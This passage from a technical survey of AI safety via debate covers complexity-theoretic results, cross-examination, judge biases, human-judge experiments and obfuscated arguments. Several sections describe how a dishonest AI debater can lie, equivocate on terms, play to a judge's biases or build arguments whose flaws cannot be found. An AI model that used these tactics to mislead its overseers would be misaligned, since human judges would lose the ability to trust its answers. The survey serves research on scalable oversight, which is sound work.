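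The encrypted message determines Alice's choice, so an unbounded Bob can work it out and win every time. If the scheme is secure, a polynomial-time Bob can do essentially no better than guess at random. Restricting the players to polynomial time raises Alice's chance of winning from 0 to about one half. If she commits to 20 bits and Bob has to name all of them, the unbounded Bob still always wins, but the polynomial-time Bob wins about once in a million games. A debate with this structure between polynomial-time players would almost always end in the wrong verdict, and neither player could find a better strategy.

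Restricted games may also have no equilibrium for training to settle at. Halpern, Pass and Reichman construct a zero-sum game in which two players compete to solve more puzzles from a list of increasing difficulty. If strong one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but very hard to invert), any polynomial-time player can gain by switching to a program that runs longer but still in polynomial time. So for every ε there is such a game without even an ε-Nash equilibrium among polynomial-time players. These games are specially built, so the result leaves open whether useful debates behave the same way.

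Real systems have missed winning deviations too. Irving and colleagues took confidence from AlphaZero, which they viewed as a debate with the rules of Go as the judge. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents against KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned by self-play, and won more than 97% of the games. The opponents won by luring KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. Human experts could copy the method, and the weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack. Scoring in Go is free of error, so these losses came entirely from KataGo's play.

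One response is to build the limits into the theorem. In the protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the debater with the correct answer can get the higher expected payoff with a strategy that runs within a stated time limit. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* likewise calls for evidence that efficient models can reach an approximate equilibrium of the whole game, though in both cases training would still have to find the strategies.

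### A correct verdict and false statements

The theorem guarantees that optimal play gives the correct one-bit verdict on a formally defined question, but not that the statements in the debate are true. A debater in a lost position loses no matter what it says, so any move it makes counts as optimal, including a false statement.

In the debate about the primes up to 16, Alice first claims there are seven, then gives eight more counts, four true and four false. Bob plays perfectly and the verdict is correct, but the transcript is still an unreliable source of facts about primes. The winner may also state falsehoods if they do not affect the verdict. For example, if the judge's algorithm ignores the second half of every statement, a debater can put anything there without giving up a winning strategy.

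Abram Demski discusses the losing side's incentives in an online essay, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. Once the first player has given the right answer, the second can concede or lie, and under zero-sum scoring conceding gains nothing. In the discussion below the essay, Demski says that the second player is "equally happy to lie". If the first player plays even slightly imperfectly, lying becomes better than conceding, because the lie might go unrefuted.

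The essay proposes a different scoring rule, under which a debater gains one point for a convincing refutation and loses two for being refuted, so that a beaten debater would rather concede. Rohin Shah objected that the first player could then lie and the second might concede without exposing the lie, for fear of a dishonest counter-refutation. He also argued that if every argument, honest or not, has a reply that convinces the judge, no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium. Demski largely gave up the case for the new rule. He and Shah both accepted that honest play wins under zero-sum scoring if debates run long enough to reach an honest argument that no dishonest reply can defeat.

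Irving and colleagues expect a losing debater to act like a Go player who is behind and starts a large fight to make the result less predictable. The debater might search for subtle arguments that could turn out to matter, which would be useful, or it might lie. They suggest graded scores between −1 and 1, so that a risky move with a worse average result lowers the debater's expected score. They also suggest telling judges to punish misleading statements that the opponent exposes, even if the result then fails to answer the original question. This would discourage lying, but the verdict would sometimes depend on who was caught misleading the judge instead of which answer is right.

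### Chosen judges and given judges

The theorem lets the designer choose a judge to suit the problem, but a human judge is given, and that judge's way of deciding determines the verdicts under optimal play. Similarly, in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, every valid judge certifies exactly one function, which may not be the one the designer intended.

The prime debate shows how much a judge's mistakes can matter. Suppose the judge tests whether a number is prime only by trying to divide it by 2, 3 and 5. Among the numbers up to 100, this judge makes just three mistakes, taking 49, 77 and 91 for primes. There are 25 primes up to 100, but if Alice says 25 and gives true counts throughout, Bob wins by steering the debate to 49, where she says there is no prime and the judge thinks there is one. If she instead says 28 and counts those three numbers as primes, she cannot lose. Perfect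 debaters therefore always produce the wrong total, even though the judge classifies 97% of the numbers correctly.

Errors can also multiply when the debaters have to learn what the judge will accept. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* constructs problems on which the best deterministic learner makes at most $d$ mistakes if the judge makes no errors, but at least on the order of $dk$ if the judge errs in $k$ rounds. It also gives cases where opposing debaters never learn the right function, while cooperating debaters learn it after a constant number of mistakes.

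Choosing a good judge may be hard. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, imagine a politician who hears two economists argue over the minimum wage. Each economist cites historical examples, which the politician can verify, and the politician announces in advance how the examples will determine the winner. In their model, deciding whether some rule always rewards the right side is NP-complete. Rules with small errors exist if the right side has far more examples to choose from. Even an arbitrary rule, such as favouring examples from countries with seven letters in their names, could then work, because the economist with more examples is more likely to have some that qualify.

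A designer can instruct, train or select human judges but cannot redesign how they reason. Belief bias and susceptibility to style are both reasons to expect their verdicts to differ from an ideal judge's. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* reports an experiment in which 369 people each judged one AI debate about a detective story with a known culprit. The experimenters rewrote the speeches of one side, sometimes the side accusing the culprit and sometimes the side accusing an innocent suspect, to exploit a bias, for instance by adding jargon, length or logical fallacies. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The experimenters kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the figure probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric, although a debater that plays to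 win would also select rhetoric that sways judges.

Debate can also correct people's beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between two AI systems. With a single AI adviser arguing for a randomly assigned side, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that debate raised human accuracy on questions about little-known science and technology from 41.3% to 57.6%. Results were mixed when the judges were AI models weaker than the debaters.

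Despite these gains, more than four in ten human verdicts in the second study were still wrong after the debate. Irving and colleagues had suggested using several judges and giving the better ones more weight. When Carro and colleagues combined human judges by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both studies used existing language models that the experimenters had not trained to win debates, so the results show how people respond to ordinary arguments from AI systems. Optimal play could make the same people's verdicts more or less accurate.

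### The opening answer

In the proposal by Irving and colleagues, the debate happens only in training. Once the system is in use, it can stop after the opening answer, though the debaters could still simulate debates to strengthen their answers. The user therefore sees no verdict, and no opponent attacks mistakes. The reason to trust the answer is that the system learned to answer in debates where a wrong answer would have lost.

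This step goes beyond the theorem, in which Alice always argues for yes and her opening position carries no information. It requires the version of debate in which each side picks its own answer, and debaters trained to answer correctly must continue to do so on new questions. There is another gap because Irving and colleagues propose that a model trained to predict human verdicts should judge most of the training debates, since human time is expensive. The opening answer then depends on how well this model imitates people, as well as on how well people judge.

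### Kovařík and Carey's model

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey propose a model centred on the opening answer. In the 2018 theorem, the judge is chosen so that optimal play is correct, whereas Kovařík and Carey take a debate design as given and ask how far from the truth optimal play can end up.

The model's debate environment contains what a designer generally cannot change: a set of possible worlds with a probability for each, the possible questions and answers, and the experiments a judge could perform. A function $\tau(q,a,w)$ measures how far answer $a$ to question $q$ is from the truth in world $w$. The designer controls the rest, including the permitted arguments, the length of the debate and the payoffs.

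In a debate game, both debaters see the actual world and choose their answers simultaneously. They then take turns making arguments, the judge performs one experiment, and the debaters receive zero-sum payoffs. The higher-scoring debater's answer becomes the outcome, and its distance from the truth is the debate error. Kovařík and Carey call a debate ε-truth promoting in a world if the error never exceeds ε, whichever equilibrium strategies the debaters use. If ε is 0, they call the debate truth promoting.

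In a simple case called feature debate, a world is a list of features $w_1, w_2, \ldots$, each a number between 0 and 1, and the question asks for the value of some function $f$ of the features. Each side makes $N$ arguments, each revealing the value of one feature. The debaters do not lie about features, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it. The judge knows how likely each world is, updates correctly on every revealed feature, and ends with an estimate $\hat f$ of the answer, but does not account for the debaters having chosen what to reveal. Each debater scores better the closer its answer is to $\hat f$ compared with the opponent's.

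The debaters therefore aim for the judge's final estimate instead of the truth. Let $\hat f^{\uparrow\downarrow}$ be the estimate when the first speaker pushes it up and the second pushes it down, both optimally, and let $\hat f^{\downarrow\uparrow}$ be the estimate with the roles reversed. If a coin toss decides who speaks first, the optimal answers are exactly those in the interval

$$[\hat f^{\uparrow\downarrow},\; \hat f^{\downarrow\uparrow}].$$

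If $f$ depends on at most $N$ features, either debater can reveal all of them without the other's help. Both ends of the interval then equal the true value, so the debate is truth promoting. If $f$ depends on even one more feature, this can fail badly.

For example, in a world where every feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the question might be whether the first ten features are all 1. In this case they are, so the true answer is 1. Before the debate, the judge puts the probability at 1/1,024. Each debater may reveal three features. The debater arguing for a higher estimate reveals three of the ten, which raises it to 1/128. The other debater reveals irrelevant features. The speaking order makes no difference, so the interval shrinks to a single point, and the only optimal answer is 1/128. Both debaters give that answer even though they know the true answer is 1.

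The judge's estimate would reach only one half if each side made nine arguments, and would be exactly right if each made ten. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one side needs a long argument while the other only has to avoid helping.

They describe two other ways for feature debates to fail. If the question is whether an odd number of the relevant features are 1, and each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the judge's probability for each answer stays at one half until the last relevant feature is known. In other debates, a dishonest player reveals an unlikely problem, and the opponent has to spend a turn revealing an equally unlikely fix. The dishonest player can repeat this until the judge runs out of patience.

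Kovařík and Carey suggest testing a debate by reversing the order of speaking. If this changes the debaters' scores a lot, the debate is probably far from truth promoting. But the test misses the ten-feature case, where the answer is almost as wrong as it can be and reversing the order changes nothing.

In that example the debaters can reveal features but cannot make claims about several at once. The prime debate allowed such claims, since Alice could state the count for a whole range and Bob could attack it. If the example allowed them too, Alice could claim that all ten features are 1, and Bob would have to name one that is 0. The judge would check that feature, and with optimal play the verdict would be correct in every world. Kovařík and Carey expect such high-level claims to be critical to debate's success.

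## Cross-examination and the claim that debate reaches NEXP, 2019 to 2020

*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of debate that a team at OpenAI ran in late 2019, with people playing the AI systems. Two people who understood a physics puzzle debated it, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one, in front of a judge who did not understand it. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

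Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with clever judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and steered the discussion away from weak points. The team therefore made debaters split their arguments into short claims and focus each new round on one disputed claim, much as Bob does in the prime debate. The new format exposed a different problem.

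### One phrase with two meanings

In one puzzle, an iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows.

"The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice and air together. The displacement of the ice alone increases, but that does not make the tub overflow. If the displacement of the ice and air together increased, the tub would overflow, but it does not increase. The dishonest debater could say the phrase meant the ice alone when the opponent attacked the claim about displacement, and the ice and air together when the opponent attacked the step from displacement to overflow.

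If a term has only two possible meanings, the opponent can ask which one applies. But each argument in these debates had a limit of 250 characters, and a precise definition of an unfamiliar concept may need far more. The judge cannot simply rule against whoever is vague, because the limit may force the honest debater to be vague too.

### A state too large to describe

Barnes and colleagues state the problem formally. The halving game behind the PSPACE theorem works because a machine with polynomial memory has configurations short enough for Alice to write out at each midpoint. But a machine that runs for $2^{100}$ steps can fill far more memory than the judge could read. Alice can then give only a short description of the midpoint, and an enormous number of exact states may fit that description.

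If she falsely claims that the machine ends in state $C$, Bob can still catch her in the first round, provided every state has exactly one predecessor and one successor. Then only one midpoint state follows from the start and only one leads to $C$, and the two differ in at least one bit. Bob asks for that bit and challenges the half of the computation that her answer contradicts.

A few rounds later, Alice has described both ends of the disputed stretch vaguely as well. Some exact midpoints fit one end and some fit the other, but none fits both. There may be exponentially many of each kind, so Bob cannot find the false half with polynomially many questions.

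### Questioning an earlier copy

In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Barnes said that she had wanted debaters to commit in advance to every claim they might need, but writing them all down was hopeless. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Voss suggested asking a version of the debater that does not know what happened later.

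This became the cross-examination rule. A debater picks an earlier statement by the opponent and writes a question about it. A copy of the opponent, taken just after it made the statement, answers without seeing anything that came later. The questioner can ask about ten times, using a fresh copy each time, and choose which answer to show the judge. The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so it costs the judge very little time. (In *Debate is efficient with your time*, "cross-examination" is the name of a different rule, under which one debater performs a computation and the other checks a single step.)

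A statement now means whatever its author would have said it meant immediately after writing it. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks the copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air, and the copy does not know which part of the argument is under attack. If it says no, the honest debater attacks the step to overflow. If it says yes, the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more. If copies disagree with one another, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. If the copies refuse to answer, Barnes and colleagues hope that rephrasing the question and then quoting the evasion will be enough, but they think some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the rule.

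They also illustrate the rule with a count of primes. Alice claims there are five primes up to 10, but there are four. She counts three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If the second range includes 5, her count for that range is right, but she has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the ranges don't overlap, but the second contains only one prime. Bob asks a copy of Alice which range she meant, then attacks either the double counting or the wrong count, depending on the answer.

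The team could not copy human debaters, so it devised substitutes. In one, each debater has a partner who leaves the room. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning to suit his current argument, Bob's partner reads the debate up to the disputed statement and answers the same question. Alice's partner then guesses which answer came from Bob's partner, and a correct guess wins the debate. The team had not tested this. A reader of the writeup pointed out that a random guess is right half the time, so any debater who expects to lose should challenge a statement. Another reader proposed comparing the two answers directly, but noted that an honest debater and partner could disagree if the question was obscure enough.

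### The Turing-machine argument

For the large computation, Bob questions copies of Alice taken at the start of the debate. He can ask for bit $i$ of the machine's state at step $k$, for any $i$ and $k$. In what Barnes and colleagues call Case 1, every such question has an answer that the copies give more than half the time. These majority answers define a complete history of the computation, although nobody writes it out.

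If that history starts correctly and ends in the wrong state, it contains an incorrect step. Bob always challenges a half that contains an incorrect step, and after 100 rounds the debate is about that step alone. A single step involves only a few bits, and Alice must now state them. If she gives the majority answers, the judge sees that the step breaks the machine's rules. If she changes a bit to make the step look legal, Bob asks the early copies for that bit. Each copy contradicts her with probability above one half, so the chance that none of ten copies contradicts her is less than one in a thousand.

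The writeup explicitly covers only this case. If every answer is a single bit, the only other possibility is an exact tie. Bob can then treat either value as Alice's commitment, because a fresh copy of her will give that value half the time.

Bob does not really need the halving. If he knows Alice's majority answers, he can go straight to the incorrect step.

### The NEXP argument on a formula

Barnes and colleagues claim that cross-examination lets debate decide every problem in NEXP, and they link to a separate proof. The claim has a short derivation from a standard NEXP-complete problem.

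The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula satisfies every clause. The formula has $2^n$ variables and $2^m$ clauses, and each clause joins three terms by "or", as in "$x_5$ or not $x_9$ or $x_{12}$". The formula is too long to write down, but a small circuit computes the contents of clause $j$ from the number $j$. Any NEXP problem can take this form. The run of an exponential-time machine fills a huge table with one row per step. Each entry depends on only a few entries in the row above, and the clauses encode these local rules.

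The debate has four steps:

1. Alice claims that the formula is satisfiable.
2. Bob names a clause number $j$.
3. Three copies of Alice, taken just after her claim, each receive the name of one variable in that clause and answer true or false.
4. The judge runs the circuit on $j$ and names Alice the winner if the answers satisfy the clause. Otherwise Bob wins.

For $m = 100$, Bob's move is 100 bits long and the copies' answers add three more.

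If the formula is satisfiable, Alice chooses a satisfying assignment before the debate and every copy answers from it. She wins whatever clause Bob names. If the formula is unsatisfiable, suppose first that Alice does not randomise. Each copy knows only which variable it has to give a value for, so its answer can depend on nothing else. Together, the answers that copies would give to all possible questions fix one assignment $a$. No assignment satisfies every clause, so $a$ violates at least one, and Bob names it. In symbols:

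$$\text{satisfiable:}\quad \exists a\, \forall j\; \text{clause } j \text{ is true under } a$$

$$\text{unsatisfiable:}\quad \forall a\, \exists j\; \text{clause } j \text{ is false under } a$$

The copies must be isolated. If Alice could see Bob's clause before answering, she could make any single clause true by calling $x_5$ true in one debate and false in another. Isolation lets the judge decide harder problems. It also removes the PSPACE upper bound of the 2018 theorem, whose recursive search evaluates each line of play separately and never has to check that Alice's answers agree across them.

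Bob can still catch a dishonest Alice who answers at random, if each copy randomises independently. He takes the more likely answer for each variable as an assignment and names a clause that this assignment violates. He then asks about each of the clause's three variables ten times. The chance that all ten copies fail to give the more likely answer is at most 1/1,024 for each variable, so he gets all three answers that violate the clause with probability above 99.7%. The repetition does not hurt an honest Alice, because her copies always agree.

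As in ordinary debate, a polynomial-time procedure that played both sides well could answer the question by itself. Here that would make P equal to NEXP, which is known to be false, so polynomial-time debaters provably cannot play this game well.

When Filan asked about intractable problems, Barnes limited the claim to questions whose answer both debaters know and called the assumption of unbounded debaters "totally unreasonable". The writeup already noted a concern about computations too long for either debater to check, and the team took up that problem next.

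### What Bob has to know about Alice

In the 2018 game, exactly one debater has a strategy that wins against every opponent. In the formula game, this holds only when the formula is satisfiable. When it is unsatisfiable, Alice has no such strategy, because every assignment makes at least one clause false. Bob has none either, because any clause he chooses in advance is true under some assignment. If he knows Alice's assignment, he can win by choosing a clause that it makes false.

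Bob can question copies before he commits to a clause, but this may not help. Imagine a hotel with $2^{100}$ rooms and $2^{100}+1$ guests. Alice claims that every guest can have a private room. Bob names two guests, two copies of Alice each say which room one of them is in, and Bob wins if the rooms are the same. (The judge can see that the claim is false by comparing the two numbers, but the example concerns how hard the flaw is to find in the details.)

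Suppose Alice secretly draws up a random room list in which only one pair of guests shares a room, and her copies inherit the list, so all their answers are consistent. Even if Bob asks about a million guests, the chance that they include both members of the pair is around one in $10^{48}$, but if he knows the list, he can name the pair and win at once.

The NEXP argument therefore requires Bob to know what Alice's copies would say, in addition to playing perfectly with unlimited computing power, because computing power alone does not reveal the outcome of a secret random choice. Barnes and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. The debaters are copies of each other, so "they know everything the other knows", including how the opponent would answer each question or, if the answers vary, how often it would give each one.

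Identical networks do not automatically have this knowledge. Two copies of a good chess player, one playing White and the other Black, may spend their time on different plans. In the AXRP interview, Barnes adds the condition that the debaters also share activations, the internal values a network computes as it runs. Bob could then in principle read Alice's plan as she forms it. That would deal with the secret room list if the shared activations contain the information and Bob can use it. Neither the interview nor the writeup reports testing this on trained systems.

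### Isolated provers and encoded answers

An older theorem reaches NEXP without giving anyone access to Alice's thoughts. In 1991 Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that NEXP is exactly the class of problems with multi-prover interactive proofs. In such a proof, a polynomial-time verifier tosses coins and questions two provers who cannot communicate with each other during the questioning. The provers work together to make the verifier accept, so neither has Bob's role of pointing out flaws.

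Checking clauses at random would not work, because a false assignment may violate only one clause in $2^{100}$. The verifier instead asks for the assignment encoded as the values of a low-degree polynomial over a finite field (a finite set of numbers with its own addition and multiplication). Two different polynomials of degree $d$ over a field of $q$ elements agree on at most a fraction $d/q$ of all points. With degree 1,000 and a field of about a million elements, they differ on at least about 99.9% of points. Changing one entry of the assignment therefore changes nearly the whole encoding.

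The verifier must also test that the answers come from a low-degree polynomial and that the encoded assignment satisfies the formula. Both tests use random points and spread any error widely enough to detect it. The protocol can be set up so that honest provers always pass and dishonest ones fail at least half the time.

The same encoding would repair the formula debate by giving Bob one randomised strategy that works against every Alice. Bob draws the verifier's questions at random and sends each to a separate copy of Alice. If her claim is true, she passes whatever he asks, so letting him choose the questions does no harm. If it is false, she fails with probability at least one half, even if her copies share a secret and Bob knows nothing about them. After 20 repetitions, a false claim survives with probability less than one in a million.

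The encoding limits how well the result applies to AI safety, because it requires the judge's checks to be written out as polynomials, and nobody can do that with a person's judgement. Theorists model such a judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers queries but whose workings no party can inspect. The two-prover theorem fails relative to a random oracle, because the verifier would need the oracle's values at field elements where it has none. The plain formula debate still works with an oracle, since the judge only has to consult it at the place Bob points to, but that version depends on Bob's knowledge of Alice.

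### Forgetful players and the upper bound

In *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* (1995), Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor had already studied competing players with imperfect recall, who may forget what they have seen and done. An Alice who forgets each question before hearing the next is in the same position as a series of isolated copies.

In their games, a polynomial-time referee passes messages between two unbounded players and controls what each one sees. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, surveys the results:

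| Alice and Bob | Problems decided |
|---|---|
| Both see everything | PSPACE |
| Both remember everything they see, but neither sees everything | EXP |
| Alice forgets, Bob remembers | NEXP |
| Bob forgets, Alice remembers | coNEXP |
| Both forget | Almost-tight bounds |

The class coNEXP is NEXP with the yes and no answers swapped. The third row is an exact result, so it includes an upper bound. It holds whether the referee must be right with probability at least two thirds or only more often than not.

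The formula debate also has a simple upper bound if Bob knows Alice's strategy and only Alice is cross-examined. A nondeterministic machine can guess the exponentially long table of all her answers and then try each of Bob's possible lines of play. Both steps take exponential time, so this kind of debate decides exactly the problems in NEXP.

But the writeup lets either debater question the other. If they swap roles, Bob can claim that a formula is satisfiable and Alice can name the clause that his copies violate. The same rules therefore also decide every problem in coNEXP. Debate under these rules could decide exactly NEXP only if NEXP and coNEXP were equal, which nobody has proved. NEXP is therefore a lower bound on what debate can decide when either debater may question the other. Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, lists cross-examination alongside other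 proposals and describes all the results there as lower bounds. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) includes cross-examination among the alternative protocols in its call for complexity-theoretic work on debate.

The 1995 games also differ from cross-examination in how players randomise. According to Feigenbaum, each player must pick a complete plan at random before play begins and follow it throughout. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a finite zero-sum game played this way has an equilibrium. Alice may forget what she has been asked, but she always remembers her plan, so she has the same secret at every move. The copies in the writeup are supposed to have no such shared secret.

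### A game that may have no equilibrium

Barnes and colleagues think the game-theoretic formulation of cross-examination "has no equilibria", because a debater wants to be unpredictable to its opponent but has to stay consistent with its own copies, and the opponent is also a copy. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two. All four players are copies of one another, a team loses if its players choose different moves, and teammates cannot coordinate without the other team finding out.

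This game has no equilibrium if two mismatched teams count as a draw. If a team always plays rock, its opponents play paper and win. If the teammates each pick a move at random, they sometimes mismatch, which their opponents can avoid by sticking to one move. For instance, a team whose members choose uniformly at random loses to a fixed move seven times in nine and wins only once in nine.

The same holds for any other mixture. Let $s$ be the probability that the randomising teammates match. Averaged over the opponents' three fixed moves, the wins and losses against matched teammates cancel, leaving the opponents an average advantage of $1-s$. If $s$ is below 1, at least one fixed move therefore gives them an advantage, and if $s = 1$, the team is predictable and loses outright. So each team always has a reply that wins more often than it loses. In an equilibrium, both teams would have to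 win more often than they lose, which is impossible in a zero-sum game.

Cross-examination can have the same defect, as the hotel example shows even with three guests and two rooms. Bob names two guests, and two copies of Alice each give the room of a different one. Bob wins if both copies give the same room.

Suppose the copies randomise independently and Bob knows the probabilities. At least two guests have the same more likely room. Let $p$ and $q$ be their probabilities of being placed there, both at least one half. If Bob names these two, the answers match with probability

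$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) \;=\; \tfrac12 + 2\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\left(q-\tfrac12\right) \;\geq\; \tfrac12.$$

Now suppose Alice knows Bob's probabilities instead. At least one of the three pairs has a probability of at most one third. She puts that pair in one room and the third guest in the other, so he wins at most a third of the time. Alice can hold Bob's chance of winning to one half by tossing fair coins, and Bob can guarantee himself one third by naming a pair at random. In an equilibrium, these two figures would have to be equal.

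If Alice's copies could share a secret list, she could choose at random which pair to put together. Bob would then win exactly one third of the time, and the game would have an equilibrium. But the shared secret would also raise Alice's chance of winning with a false claim from one half to two thirds, and in the large hotel it would make her almost certain to win.

In *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues treat teams with limited communication as single players with imperfect recall and study how hard it is to compute equilibria in the resulting games. Deciding whether such a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium in which players make independent random choices is NP-hard, even if the game involves no other randomness.

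"Optimal play" therefore needs a new definition before the NEXP claim is precise. The definition used for ordinary debate, in which each side secures the best result it can guarantee, still works for a true claim, because Alice can guarantee a win and the problem of a missing equilibrium does not arise. For a false claim, the results that the two sides can guarantee do not always determine who wins. In the formula debate with independent copies and repeated questions, Alice cannot guarantee herself even a 0.3% chance of winning, but Bob may not be able to guarantee himself much of a chance either.

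One solution is to use a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds knowing it. If Alice commits first, she is certain to win the formula debate when her claim is true, and Bob wins with probability at least 99.7% when it is false. This makes the derivation sound, but Bob knows Alice's strategy only because the equilibrium is defined that way. Because the writeup lets both sides answer cross-examination, the order would also have to depend on the question, with the debater who claims to have the exponentially long object committing first.

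Training does not impose such an order by itself. If Alice and Bob learn together, Bob adapts to Alice's current errors, and she can then move them elsewhere. Barnes and colleagues thought the incentives might produce strange or unstable behaviour in training. They told the judge to assume that at least one debater is completely honest, arguing that verdicts between two liars do not affect optimal play. But they worried that a network early in training may mostly face debates between two liars, and that it may never learn the honest strategy if the judge does not reliably reward the less dishonest side.

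## Debaters with limited computing power, 2020 to 2024

The PSPACE and NEXP arguments assume that the honest debater can find any flaw, however much computation that takes. In one of OpenAI's physics debates, the honest debater could not find the flaw in an argument of a few sentences. Barnes and colleagues called this difficulty the long computation problem in early 2020.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

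The debate was about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes played both sides. She believed that without friction the two jets had to reach equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to give one pipe a higher pressure and a longer jet. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not say where the error was.

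Under the team's rules, an argument stood if the opponent could not point to a flaw in it. A judge might still have preferred the argument about perpetual motion, which is simpler, but that would have meant weighing two whole arguments against each other. The team wanted debates to be decided by one small claim, which seemed more likely to work in fields the judge does not understand.

Barnes and colleagues also give a version with counting. Suppose both debaters can count exactly in small ranges but only estimate in larger ones, and both know the exact total for one very large range. Alice claims a total that is 8 too high. She does not know the true counts for the two halves, so she estimates them and adds about 4 to each. Bob knows her total is wrong, but he has the same estimates, so he must pick a half at random. The average excess halves each round, and after 20 rounds it is below 0.00001.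 If the estimates are good, the debate will probably end at a small range where Alice's count is correct.

In the earlier prime debate, Bob guessed while Alice knew the true counts. Here Alice knows no more than Bob does, but she still usually wins.

### Obfuscated arguments

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that people could deliberately build obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument reaches a false conclusion through a large number of steps, of which only a few are wrong, and neither debater knows which. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that optimal play might be computationally intractable. Barnes and Christiano added that a dishonest debater could often make it intractable in ordinary language, with arguments that looked much like honest ones. As far as they could tell, a debater could do this for every physics question they had been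 using.

Their recipe starts with a subclaim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong. The debater argues for the subclaim and for the step from it to the answer, then defends each in the same way. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support the false answer easily.

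A version in formal logic shows why the flaw is so hard to find. Let $F$ be the false statement that Alice defends. She picks a statement $A$ that neither debater can settle and that has an even chance of being true. She then makes two claims, $A$ and $A \Rightarrow F$. An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so exactly one of these claims is false. Alice defends the first with another unsettled statement $B$ and the second with $C$, which gives her four claims:

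| If | the only false claim is |
|---|---|
| $A$ is false and $B$ is true | $B \Rightarrow A$ |
| $A$ is false and $B$ is false | $(B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A$ |
| $A$ is true and $C$ is true | $C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$ |
| $A$ is true and $C$ is false | $(C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)) \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$ |

The four cases are equally likely. If Alice continues for 20 levels, she has about a million claims, and exactly one is false. Bob knows this, but his chance of steering the debate to that claim is about one in a million.

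### Why it is not enough to know that a flaw exists

Bob could tell the judge that there must be an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano explain why this may not help when the question is whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge, has any prime factors besides itself. It does, and a fast test shows this without finding the factors. The example assumes that neither debater can factor the number.

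Bob presents a primality test and a proof that the test is reliable. Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. A composite number must have a prime factor no larger than its square root, so she divides the range up to the square root in half and claims that neither half contains one. RSA-2048 has exactly one prime factor in that range, so one of her claims is false. If Bob could always tell which, dividing the false half again, about a thousand times over, would lead him to the factor. A winning strategy against Alice's argument is therefore a method for factoring RSA-2048. If Bob guesses each time, he succeeds with probability roughly $2^{-1024}$.

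Alice can also copy his complaint and say that his proof must contain an error she cannot locate. Every step of his proof that the judge checks is correct, but so is almost every step of hers. The judge would have to check so many steps to tell the proofs apart that the debaters might as well write out their arguments in full and have a model trained to imitate a human check them.

Barnes and Christiano do not expect this example to defeat a debate. Bob could explain that checking his proof is far easier than factoring, so Alice should have been able to find any error in it. In the physics debates, the honest debater often had no such explanation. A physicist may distrust an approach because similar ones have become messy before, and that experience is hard to turn into steps a layperson can check.

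A judge also can't identify a dishonest argument by its length, because honest arguments can be long too. One honest argument had about 30 claims when less than half of it had been written out. The debaters' estimates for its final claims differed by at most about four percentage points (100% versus 96%), and a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

The evidence is informal. Barnes and Christiano give examples but no success rates. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. The logical example is stronger evidence, but it needs a supply of statements that neither debater can settle, and it is unclear how often real questions provide one.

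Barnes and Christiano concluded that with polynomial-time debaters, a judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA. This class is like NP, except that the checker may use randomness and has a small probability of error. They had hoped that debaters with clever internal representations could show a judge selected parts of an exponentially large argument. They now thought the judge could trust an argument only if a random search would probably find a flaw if there were one. This holds if the argument is short, or if its conclusion fails only when many steps are wrong.

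The PSPACE theorem is unaffected, since an unbounded Bob would factor the number and settle every open statement. But an obfuscated argument is a lie that debaters with limited computing power can't refute, even though a refutation exists. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* describes the result as a forced draw, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still described finding a remedy as an area of active research.

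### One prover can already reach PSPACE

It is unclear what purpose the second debater serves if it cannot find the flaws. Deciding problems in PSPACE does not require a second debater, because a polynomial-time judge can decide every problem in that class with a single unbounded player.

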